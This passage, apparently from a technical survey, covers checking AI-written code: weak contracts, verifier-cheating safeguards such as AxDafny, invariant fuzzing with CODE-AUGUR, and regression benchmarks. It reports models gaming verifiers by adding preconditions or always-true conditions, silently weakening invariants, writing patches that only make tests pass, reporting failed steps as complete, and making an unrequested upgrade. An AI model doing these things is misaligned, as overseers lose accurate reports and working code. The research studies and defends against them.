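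Vempaty and colleagues also examined the contracts directly. Of the fully verified LeetCode programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. They compared the preconditions of these programs with the reference ones and tested the postconditions with Post2Exe, a VeriContest tool. Only 535 programs, or 40.7 percent, passed, although a few of the others may have had postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert. This is a problem for anyone who wants to review the contract instead of the code. Even if the current code is correct, an agent could later replace it with worse code that still satisfies a contract that is too weak.

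### Agents with a free choice of what to prove

The experiments described so far required the model to verify its program. Dan Luu tested what coding agents do when they are told to use a formal tool but can choose what to prove. For *agentic testing* (2026), he had GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, in Rust. The task came from his earlier experiment, *pl tokens*, in which the agents worked from the format's published standard without access to the internet or the tests.

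Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave only the task, and most of the others added a short instruction such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use property-based testing". He ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the programs that passed every hidden test. No prompt did dramatically better than the others, and the one with only the task scored well above average.

The agents with formal tools mostly proved things that had little to do with the likely bugs. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers were greater than zero and no larger than a given limit, then concluded the same thing. Agents using Lean mostly proved facts about arithmetic and avoided the difficult parts of the format. With TLA+, 159 of 160 agents wrote a model of Zstd, but Luu found no case where an error in the model led to a change in the Rust code. Kani, which checks the Rust code itself, did slightly better and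 caught one real bug in 160 runs.

Some agents used a solver to prove properties of a calculation in Zstd and then coded it incorrectly, and their proofs missed the bug. The calculation adds a first byte, 256 times a second byte, and 32,512. Many agents, including these, replaced the last addition with a bitwise "or", which combines two numbers digit by digit in binary. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the "or" gives 32,512. Both versions give the same answer when the second byte is 0, so an easy test using that value would miss the mistake.

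The agents hardly used formal methods properly, so the experiment does not show that these methods are useless. The agents were not much better at other techniques. Of the 160 told to use QuickCheck, a random testing tool, 63 checked only one property. Luu also warns against reading much into the ranking, since it comes from one model and one task, and he did not publish full details of the setup. Small quirks can change such a ranking a lot. In *pl tokens*, 36 of 40 Clojure programs at medium effort failed tests because of one mistake in converting bytes.

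In Luu's experience, agents often improve quickly if someone looks at their work and adds a few sentences of guidance, so his results are best taken as evidence about unsupervised agents with short instructions. For a reviewer, the results mean that accepted proofs are weak evidence about a program until someone has checked what the proofs are about.

Many of the agents' proofs were about a separate description of Zstd rather than the Rust code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a language model writing such a description may leave out an error path, and the proofs will still succeed. They recommend producing the description with a translator that follows fixed rules, because fixing one faulty rule corrects the translation of every program that used it. A check that takes less work is to run the description and the program on the same inputs and compare the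 results. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their warning fits what Luu observed.

### Testing whether a contract is too weak

Some contracts are empty because nothing satisfies their assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics, in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

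*KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for Rust code, includes a simple test for this. After the verifier accepts a contract, the system adds a postcondition that is always false and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the original contract was vacuous. The test takes only one more verifier run, but it would not flag "m is not negative" as too weak a contract for the maximum function. That function does return a value, so the proof of the false postcondition would fail and the contract would pass the test.

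*SpecAgent* (2026) has a test that would catch this contract. It checks whether the contract alone proves that two calls to the function return the same result. With "m is not negative", one call could return 0 and the other 7, so the proof fails and the system reports a possible weakness. But some contracts leave a choice open on purpose, for example by allowing a list of accounts in any order, so a person or a model has to decide whether the freedom is intended.

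Mutation, which SpecSyn uses to strengthen new contracts, can also reveal weak ones in existing programs. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) made 40 kinds of small change to 794 real Dafny programs and looked for changed programs that still verified. In one example, a function should return all the elements that two lists have in common. Its postcondition requires every returned element to be in both lists, but does not require the function to return every common element. If someone deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the function always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it.

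When a changed program still verifies, the contract may be weak, or the change may have made no difference to what the program does. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 such programs by hand and found only five weak specifications. This takes a lot of reading, although a language model could now do some of it. *SpecRL* (2026) avoids part of the problem by replacing changed programs with plausible wrong outputs, which a model proposes and the contract should reject.

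A more serious limit is that mutation treats the existing code as correct. Suppose the contract for the maximum function is "m is 0". The faulty function satisfies it, and any change that makes the function return something else breaks the proof. Mutation would therefore rate the contract as strong, even though the contract guarantees the wrong behaviour. Detecting the error requires some information about what the user wanted.

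### Comparing the contract with a description

Clover (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an early system built on GPT-4, gets this information from an English description of the function. It checks that the code, the contract and the description all agree, with one check in each direction between each pair, six in all. In one check, Dafny verifies the code against the contract. In the other five, Clover prompts GPT-4 to recreate one item from just one of the others, then compares the result with the original.

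For the maximum function, the description was "Returns the maximum value m present in the array". From this, GPT-4 wrote a contract requiring that the array not be empty, no element be larger than m and some element equal m. Dafny then proved this contract equivalent to the original. If the original had been "m is not negative" or "m is 0", the equivalence proof would have failed.

The following table shows how each kind of check would treat three bad contracts for the function that always returns 0.

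| Contract | Added false postcondition | Two calls compared | Mutation | Comparison with a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a precondition that no list satisfies | detects | misses | detects | detects |
| m is not negative | misses | detects | detects | detects |
| m is 0 | misses | misses | misses | detects |

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each. They weakened the contract in some versions, changed the description in others, and changed two of the three items (code, contract and description) together in the rest. Dafny alone would have accepted all 240 faulty versions, but Clover accepted none. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each check could run ten times.

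Clover also found mistakes in an existing collection of Dafny programs. It could handle 33 of the 50 programs and rejected nine of these. Six of the nine were faulty, including one with a postcondition that was too weak. The 24 that Clover accepted were all correct.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Each program was a single short function, and its description had to determine exactly one output for every input. Requests to coding agents are rarely so precise. Clover counted two pieces of code as equivalent if their outputs matched on five inputs, which would be too few for anything complicated. GPT-4 also often missed omissions when one description contained information that the other lacked. The same model did all the rewriting, so it could misinterpret a description in the same way each time.

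### Protecting a specification from the agent

If people already have a good specification, the main task is to stop the agent from changing it. Models sometimes find ways to satisfy a verifier without doing the task. AxDafny, a system that writes Dafny programs and proofs, has several checks against this. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe the order in which it applies them:

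1. A program confirms that every precondition and postcondition in the original file is still there.
2. A filter rejects language features that make Dafny accept a claim without proof.
3. Dafny tries to verify the program.
4. A language model looks for other ways of cheating, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

The first check would not by itself stop an agent from adding a precondition, such as "the list has one element", that makes the problem much easier. Breen and colleagues' rules for accepting a final solution do forbid this. The training system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* compares the whole specification with a fixed copy and rejects any added precondition. This comparison overrides the verifier's result, so a model gets a penalty instead of a reward for solving an easier problem. In training runs with a 35-billion-parameter model,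 such attempts fell to almost none on the Dafny tasks once they stopped earning a reward.

These checks protect a specification but do not show whether it is correct. Breen and colleagues therefore had to review the specifications for their own benchmark of 250 competition problems, and a language model found 14 that did not match the problem. One represented a set of chosen objects as a list without forbidding duplicates, so a program could have chosen the same object twice. The team corrected all 14. They also replaced programs with ones that always return a constant or nothing, and none of these passed verification in the 234 cases where the test applied.

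With these specifications, acceptance meant much more than it did in the HumanEval experiment. AxDafny verified 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. When Breen and colleagues translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competition's tests, 38 passed and 89 exceeded a time or memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer, although a program that runs out of time may not have shown all its mistakes. The specifications did not mention speed, so an agent could choose a slow method that was easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python.

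### A second author for the specification

In AxDafny, as in Necula's proof-carrying code, whoever writes the code does not choose what to prove. Qian and colleagues tested models under this restriction by replacing the models' own contracts with carefully prepared ones, and the verifiers accepted more programs in nearly every case. With their full method, including repairs after failed proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 produced accepted code for 91 of 100 problems in C and for all 100 in each of the other languages. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in a good contract, but a capable model does not seem to need to write its own contract to pass.

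Someone still has to write the contract, and a second model is an imperfect substitute for a person who knows the requirement. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write specifications for 581 competition problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right, the other leading models between 51.1 and 57.8 percent, and open models no more than 25.5 percent. Newer models would probably do better. However, giving the job to a separate agent is not enough if both agents use the same model. Vempaty and colleagues' stricter pipeline had a separate agent for the specification, and more than half of the contracts for its working LeetCode programs still did not pass. A model from another company might make different mistakes, and a person could then check the places where the two contracts disagree.

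A model's review of the contract has similar limits. Agarwal and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with the results of running each specification on test cases. The model missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught. AxDafny's last check and Clover's comparison of descriptions both depend on such verdicts. The most useful tests included inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs. These inputs exposed faulty specifications that the competition's official tests had missed.

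## Tests that try to break the invariants a model states

A verifier can accept a contract that is too weak, so detecting the weakness requires a separate test. A false condition is easier to expose, because a single run that violates it disproves it. Several recent systems therefore have a language model state what should always hold in a program, then run or explore the program to look for a violation. This doesn't require a proof, so it also works on large programs that nobody has prepared for a verifier.

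### Turning a verdict into an assertion

When a coding agent suspects a security flaw, it can run the program on a suitable input to find out. When it decides that a function is secure, it usually moves on, and nothing tests the assumptions behind that decision. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, present a system that writes these assumptions into the code and attacks them:

1. The agent reads the code and its documentation and writes a threat model, which lists what an attacker can control and which data matter for security.
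2. It picks a place in the code and looks for a way to break an assumption that the developers made there. If it finds one, it records a suspected bug.
3. If it concludes that the place is secure, it writes the condition behind that conclusion into the source code as an assertion.
4. A fuzzer runs the program and searches for an input that makes the assertion fail.
5. When an assertion fails, the agent examines the input and the state of the program. If the behaviour is insecure, the agent has found a possible bug. If it is harmless, the condition was too strong, so the agent revises it and the fuzzer tries again.
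6. The system reports a bug only if it has an input that triggers the bug from outside the program, as a real attacker would have to.

For many conditions that compare two numbers, the system guides the fuzzer in step 4 by measuring how close each run comes to a violation. In the accounts program, an input that leaves a balance of 3 is closer to breaking "no balance is negative" than one that leaves 80, so the fuzzer would keep the first input and vary it further.

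Luo and colleagues chose a fuzzer over a second language model because a second model would tend to miss the same cases as the first. But step 5 still uses a language model to judge whether a violation matters. If the model wrongly classifies a violation as harmless, it may weaken the invariant until the bug no longer violates it, and later tests will then miss the bug.

### The channel counts in Little CMS

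Luo and colleagues illustrate the method with a bug in Little CMS, a widely used library that converts colours between formats. Each conversion uses a colour space and a pixel format to describe the same pixels. The colour space determines how many channels a pixel has, such as one for grey or three for red, green and blue. The pixel format determines how many values the program reads for each pixel, which must match the number of channels.

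The library checks that the pixel format and the colour space use the same colour model, which normally ensures that their channel counts agree. But a pixel format can declare a wildcard for any colour model, and the check then passes without comparing anything. An attacker can therefore supply a colour profile that gives the pixel format 13 channels and the colour space only one channel.

There is no visible error at that point, because the program has only stored two whole numbers. Later, in another part of the library, a loop runs 13 times over a four-byte buffer and reads past the end of the buffer. An agent that reads the check may well conclude that the counts always agree. In CODE-AUGUR, it would have to write "the format's channel count equals the colour space's channel count" where the library sets up the conversion.

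The assertion makes the bug easier for the fuzzer to find. An input that causes the crash must pass the library's checks, declare too many channels and then reach the faulty loop, but the assertion fails once the mismatched counts get through the setup. The assertion also applies to every path that reaches it, including paths the agent never considered.

The example shows how the mechanism works, but it isn't evidence of a large advantage. The benchmark contains two Little CMS bugs. CODE-AUGUR and Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, both found the same one and missed the other when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, only CODE-AUGUR found that bug.

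### How many bugs the assertions found

Luo and colleagues compared CODE-AUGUR with Claude Code and Atlantis. Atlantis combines fuzzers with language models and won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They tested the systems on 39 bugs that the competition's organisers had planted in open-source programs and 24 real ones from OSV, a public vulnerability database. Each system had four hours and up to $100 of model use per task.

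| Benchmark and model | CODE-AUGUR | Atlantis | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, Sonnet 4.6 | 33 known, 26 new | 25 known, 11 new | 32 known, 12 new |
| Competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 known, 22 new | 21 known, 14 new | 29 known, 7 new |
| OSV, Sonnet 4.6 | 8 known, 50 new | 9 known, 20 new | 10 known, 26 new |
| OSV, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 known, 40 new | 8 known, 2 new | 8 known, 11 new |

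CODE-AUGUR found 34 to 370 percent more bugs than the tools it was compared with. The smallest gain was over Claude Code on the competition's programs, using Sonnet. The largest was over Atlantis on OSV, using DeepSeek, not counting two programs that Atlantis could not run on.

CODE-AUGUR's advantage over Claude Code comes entirely from new bugs. With Sonnet, CODE-AUGUR reproduced 41 of the 63 known bugs and Claude Code reproduced 42, but CODE-AUGUR found 76 new bugs to Claude Code's 38. Of CODE-AUGUR's 50 new bugs on OSV, 37 were in four versions of one program, gpsd, where Claude Code found none. In the other OSV programs, Claude Code found 26 new bugs and CODE-AUGUR found 13.

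Luo and colleagues counted crashes at different places in the code as separate bugs, so one mistake can also count as several. CODE-AUGUR's lead is broader on the competition's programs. With the results from both models combined, it found new bugs in 16 of the 23 groups of tasks, compared with nine for Claude Code and five for Atlantis.

Luo and colleagues sorted the bugs CODE-AUGUR found by how it found them, to see how much the invariants contributed. With Sonnet, it found 45 of 117 bugs through broken invariants, 54 through the agent's reading of the code, and 18 through ordinary crashes during fuzzing. With DeepSeek, it found only 30 of 100 through broken invariants, and they observed that this model lost focus over the long task of setting and revising invariants. They did not run an ablation with the invariants switched off, so it is unclear how many of the 45 bugs the agent would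 have found anyway.

With Sonnet, a CODE-AUGUR audit cost $45.41 on average, compared with $73.90 for Atlantis and $16.04 for Claude Code. Claude Code found almost twice as many bugs per dollar as CODE-AUGUR with Sonnet, and running it three times might have closed some of the gap in total bugs found. But CODE-AUGUR with DeepSeek found 100 bugs at $2.19 per audit, while Claude Code with Sonnet found 80.

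CODE-AUGUR also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them by the time of the paper. Eleven of the 22 were in gpsd. Not all were memory errors; in the tunnelling program chisel, for example, a pattern for permitted addresses could also match longer addresses that contained one.

Luo and colleagues do not report how often the agent's invariants were false. An overseer would most want this number, because it would show how far to trust such an invariant before anyone has tried to break it.

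### An incomplete fix in gpsd

An invariant that stays in the code can also test a later repair. The program gpsd reads data from satellite-navigation receivers and keeps a list with room for 184 satellites. CODE-AUGUR's agent wrote the invariant that the count of visible satellites never exceeds 184. More than ten receiver drivers set this count, some by copying it directly from the incoming data, and more than ten other functions use it to loop through the list. A malicious message could set the count to 256, and the program would then read past the end of the list.

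Luo and colleagues checked the invariant against four months of changes to gpsd. After a report of one crash, gpsd's developers limited the loop in the function that had crashed. The fix took a day and stopped that crash. But the stored number could still be 256 and other functions used it, so the invariant still failed.

Five days after the report, the developers began to limit the number of satellites in the drivers instead, as the invariant required. A second crash, in a different driver, had involved a violation of the same condition, and the developers made the last of these fixes months later. Then a violation turned out to be legitimate because one kind of receiver can report 230 satellites, so the developers enlarged the list to 230.

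This last violation is a reason to be cautious about stored invariants. An assertion with the original limit would have failed on a working receiver, and an agent told to preserve it might have discarded real satellites. The invariant was not part of gpsd during those four months, so the history shows what it would have caught but not how the developers would have responded.

Language models often write incomplete fixes like the first one. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that made the tests pass but didn't fix the cause.

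### Properties inferred from documentation

CODE-AUGUR's agent derives its invariants from what an attacker might do, but an agent can also derive them from what developers have written in the code about how it should behave. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a condition, called a property, and a tool tests the code against it on random inputs. Programmers use this method less than ordinary tests because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 come up with the properties.

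The agent reads a module's code and documentation, and looks at how other code calls it. It then proposes properties of a few standard kinds, such as a round trip, where decoding an encoded message should return the original, or a relation between two functions or between a fast version of a function and a simple one. It is instructed to test only properties that are explicit in the module's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent writes and runs the tests, and if one fails, it considers whether the test or the code is wrong.

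For example, one function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent inferred that joining the chunks should restore the dictionary. The test failed because the function kept returning the first chunk. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, the agent found that a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors. The developers accepted fixes for both.

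Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They checked a random sample of 50 by hand and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent worth reporting to the developers. The sample excluded the fifth of reports that Claude scored lowest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid. A report cost $5.56 on average, or about $10 per valid bug.

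Many of the invalid reports came from wrong guesses about what the developers wanted. The requests library has a class called LookupDict, which is built on Python's dictionary type. The agent tested it and found that it didn't behave like a dictionary, but a developer had explained years earlier that it wasn't meant to. The agent also reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar, but agreed that it was confusing.

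People find such cases hard to judge too. The two reviewers' initial verdicts had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A failed test shows that the code violates the stated property, but someone who knows what the code is for has to decide which is wrong.

The 44 percent of reports that were invalid is the closest available figure for how often a model's stated invariants are false. However, it covers only properties that failed testing and that the agent still classed as correct after a second check.

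### Anthropic's comparison of four methods

If the aim is only to find bugs, stating invariants and trying to break them may be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. A logic bug breaks one of a program's implicit rules, which the study calls invariants. It usually doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer doesn't detect it.

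In agentic code review, the model reads the code, looks for places that might break a rule, and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always follows a rule. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains that every failure in the argument points to a possible bug. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate checks the model wrote. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program on symbols instead of actual values, and a solver works out which inputs would lead to a given result.

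*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment, which used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, nine in the database SQLite and the rest in image and compression software. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed code. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input for which the fixed and unfixed versions gave different results. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which invariant the bug broke.

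| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing was the method closest to CODE-AUGUR, since Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, also describes it as fuzzing with checks supplied by the model. The study therefore did test invariants written as executable checks, and they hardly helped. A poor choice of invariant can't be the whole explanation, because fuzzing found only one bug even when the researchers supplied the right invariant. Either the model's checks did not capture the rule, or the fuzzer never produced an input that broke it. The second seems likely for SQLite, where an input may need a table, its contents and a query that fit together. The symbolic engine also contributed little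 to the score for symbolic execution. The model spotted the 13 bugs while reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two.

These results conflict less with CODE-AUGUR's than they seem to. CODE-AUGUR also found more bugs by reading the code than by any other method. Across both models, reading accounted for 101 of its 217 benchmark bugs, compared with 75 from broken invariants. CODE-AUGUR also did no better than Claude Code on known bugs, the only kind in Anthropic's benchmark.

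The kinds of bug differ as well. In CODE-AUGUR's benchmarks, every bug had to cause a crash, and the conditions that prevent crashes often compare two numbers, such as a count and a limit. A fuzzer can measure how close it is to breaking such a condition, but it has no obvious way to measure how close a query is to returning the wrong rows.

The two best methods were code review and informal proofs. When the model knew the invariant, code review found nearly twice as many bugs and informal proofs found more than twice as many. This agrees with the contract benchmarks, in which models had more trouble specifying what a program should do than proving that it does so. A person who writes down the right invariant therefore helps a model find bugs, even if no tool checks the invariant automatically.

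The bugs that Anthropic found in current software fit the same pattern. Using informal proofs, it found more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run. In one of them, Antipov reports, the checker misapplied a rule about pointers to a 32-bit comparison and accepted a dangerous memory read. Anthropic also asked Claude to prove that Rust code without the "unsafe" keyword never touches invalid memory. Claude found several dozen problems, including a five-line program that reads freed memory. In both cases, the rule was clear in advance. Anthropic used code review to find the flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, a chip-security project, where the rules were probably less explicit.

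Newer models are better at inferring the invariants. When Anthropic had nine models review code without giving them the invariants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The benchmark is small, and some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall some of the old bugs.

The study measured bugs found but not the evidence left for the overseer. Even when CODE-AUGUR finds nothing, it leaves a list of conditions that other people can read and try to break again, while a code review that finds nothing leaves only the model's claim that the code is sound.

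### A TLA+ invariant for etcd

A model checker can try to break an invariant by exploring the states of a formal model instead of running the program. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (Erdem, 2026), a tool called attest used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do this for the database etcd. Erdem gave the tool an empty list of properties, whereas some TLA+ benchmarks supply the invariants.

An etcd client can hold a lease, which expires unless the client keeps renewing it. The replies to these renewals wait in a queue. If the client cancels the lease and then reads the queue, it may receive an old reply that gives the lease three more seconds. A program that uses the lease as a lock may then wrongly act as though it still holds the lock.

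Erdem wrote a small program that triggers the problem and gave attest the code and recordings of four runs. The model wrote a TLA+ description of the lease and an invariant requiring that, once the lease is cancelled and the client has read a reply, the reply's revision is no older than the database's current one. TLC found a violation after exploring 55 states, and the whole run cost about 30 cents.

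To check that the tool's instructions had not given the answer away, Erdem repeated the test without the tool, using neutral event names and not mentioning bugs. Claude proposed four invariants, including one that covered the problem, and identified the event that broke that invariant.

This is a single case, and the recordings already contained the failure, so the model only had to identify it. Someone reported the bug after the model's training ended, but the model had already learned how etcd works, and Erdem says a careful person would have noticed the problem in the same recording. The invariant may also be too strong, because it doesn't specify the order of events. A client that reads a reply and then cancels the lease could violate it even when nothing is wrong, unless the rest of the TLA+ description excludes that order.

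According to Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct.

### What surviving an attack shows

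An input that violates an invariant proves that the code and the invariant disagree, and anyone can replay it without trusting the model that wrote the invariant. Finding no violation is weaker evidence, because it covers only the runs the fuzzer tried, and it is no evidence at all if none of them reached the assertion. In Little CMS, a fuzzer that never produced the wildcard format would have missed the false invariant.

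If a transfer function breaks an invariant for only one amount, random inputs will probably miss that amount, but an attacker who reads the code may find it immediately. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) argues from experience that no random test is thorough enough, and that when a fuzzer misses a bug, the programmer should improve the fuzzer before fixing the bug.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the strength of the attack. In Dan Luu's Zstd experiment, the agents often tested their own code poorly. Some used four identical streams of data to test a feature that handles four streams, so the test could not reveal whether the code had mixed them up. In a later test, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu found that the newer model's fuzzing was more structured and exposed real bugs. He could not tell whether this improved the finished programs,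 because almost all of them passed every test.

Different testing tools also find different bugs. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared a fuzzer with a system based on a language model, both of which Google uses to test the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the language model system found 45, and only about a quarter of the bugs were the same. A separate experiment put the potential overlap at roughly 60 percent. Even with that much overlap, an invariant that survives testing by one tool may fail when tested by the other.

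Tests that try to break an invariant cannot reveal that it is too weak. matklad describes a bug in Rust's regular expression library involving the pattern ".abb|b", which matches either any character followed by "abb", or just "b". In the text "zabb", the correct first match is the whole text, but the library returned "b". This bug would not have violated the invariant "the returned text fits the pattern", because "b" does fit. matklad's own fuzzer found the bug, and he recommends comparing such code with a simpler version that gives the right answer.

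Model checking covers more cases, but only within the formal model. For another program, which Erdem had written to be correct, six invariants held in all 485,401 states that TLC explored.

A proof about a piece of code covers all of that code's inputs. The essay *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues for fuzzing a model's written assumptions and describes theorem provers as too rigid to scale economically. That view now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Fuzzing still has the advantage of needing no proof.

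Luo and colleagues did not test their system against an attacker who can hide a flaw in a program's source code. An agent hiding a flaw could state only invariants that the flaw does not violate, and no amount of fuzzing would break them.

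## Whether invariants survive later changes to the code

A later edit to the code can make a true invariant false. An agent that maintains an invariant has to notice when a change affects it, decide whether to change the code or the invariant, and then repair the proofs and tests that depended on it. Maintaining invariants is a different ability from writing them, and researchers have measured it much less.

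### A fee of 1 per transfer

Suppose the bank tells an agent to add a fee of 1 to each transfer. A holds 100 and B holds 50. After a transfer of 30 from A to B, A holds 69 and B holds 80. The total has fallen from 150 to 149, so the invariant that it stays 150 is now false.

The agent could reject the change and report the conflict. That is the right response if nobody with authority asked for the fee, but a bank that does want the fee is left without it.

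It could instead add an account that collects the fees. After the transfer this account holds 1, and the three balances add up to 150. The invariant now covers one more account but is as strict as before. If a bug destroys 5, the sum is 145 and the check fails.

Or the agent could weaken the invariant to "the total is at most 150". The new code satisfies this, but so does a program that loses 5 on every transfer, or one that empties both accounts.

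An honest revision changes an invariant because the requirements have changed, permits only what the new requirements call for, and is visible to the people responsible for the rule. Silent weakening loosens an invariant so that the code passes, without telling those people. Adding the fee account is an honest revision if the agent also reports it. So is changing the invariant to "The total is 150 minus the number of transfers so far", which no longer keeps the total at 150 but allows only the fee and no other loss.

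A solver can prove that the new condition is weaker, but it can't determine whether the bank wanted a weaker one. Every state with a total of 150 also has a total of at most 150, while a state with a total of 140 meets only the new condition.

The fee also affects the transfer's precondition, which wasn't part of the request. That precondition let A's owner send up to the whole balance. With the fee, sending all 100 leaves A at −1, which breaks the invariant that no balance is negative. The agent has to lower the limit to 99, so callers can no longer send the whole balance.

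### Old behaviour over many changes

The benchmarks that follow agents through long series of changes use tests instead of stated invariants. If a test passes before a change and fails after it, developers call this a regression.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from the histories of 68 Python projects. On average, a task covers 71 commits over 233 days. One agent looks at which tests fail and writes a short list of requirements, a second agent changes the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The tests come from the final version of the project, so every regression breaks behavior that the developers still required at that point.

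Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. The measure is strict, because one broken test counts against the model even if it fixes the problem in the next round. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company on the benchmark's main measure, so these figures from March 2026 are probably too low for current models.

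SWE-CI starts agents from code that people wrote, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has them write a program from scratch and then extend it several times, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests of new behaviour at 28.1 percent of checkpoints, but at 14.8 percent when tests from earlier checkpoints also counted. Some of the gap may come from mistakes that the agent made early and never fixed, rather than from features that later broke.

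The newest of these benchmarks, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026), tested nine models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then update it to version 5.5. Most steps are graded on old behaviour as well as new. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 percent of the steps, but it completed every step of a task in only 18.5 percent of its attempts. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model completed every step in any attempt.

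In some steps, the agent must change behaviour that an earlier step required. For instance, Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some arithmetic. The agent has to alter that part and preserve everything else, as with the fee. Tasks of this kind had the lowest success rate, 2.9 percent across all models, compared with 13.9 percent for moving an existing program to newer versions of its framework. But these tasks also require the agent to build the whole system first, which may explain much of the difference. Zeng and colleagues have not yet run the steps separately from a correct starting point, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure comes from losing old behaviour.

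The agents' reports on their own work were little help in identifying failed steps. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no problem. Of all the steps with such reports, 57 percent had failed, compared with 65 percent of steps overall. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more reliable, because only 26 percent of the steps it reported this way had failed, compared with 43 percent of its steps overall.

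In some failures, the agent had noticed the problem and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0, but accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace.

In successful runs, the agent more often compared the program with something it had not written itself. In one task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a run that passed, the agent made the same upgrade, but it compared the result with the original application, found the difference and undid the upgrade.

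### Patches and speedups that change something else

A security patch is supposed to add one rule, such as "a stranger cannot run code on this server", and leave the program's other behaviour unchanged. Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password therefore counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the application's other behaviour.

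Mierczuk and colleagues tested two models on six vulnerabilities, in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and three other programs. They varied the workflow, from a single attempt to repeated attempts with a validator, and how complete and correct the information in the prompt was. Both models had a low success rate by this standard. Some patches fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed the application's behaviour. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change behaviour, add a vulnerability or hide one than to fix the original.

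That conclusion applies best to difficult repairs. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes touched several files, functions or paths through the code, and the models would probably have done better on simpler ones. The two models also graded the patches, although each checked the other's work and people reviewed the disagreements.

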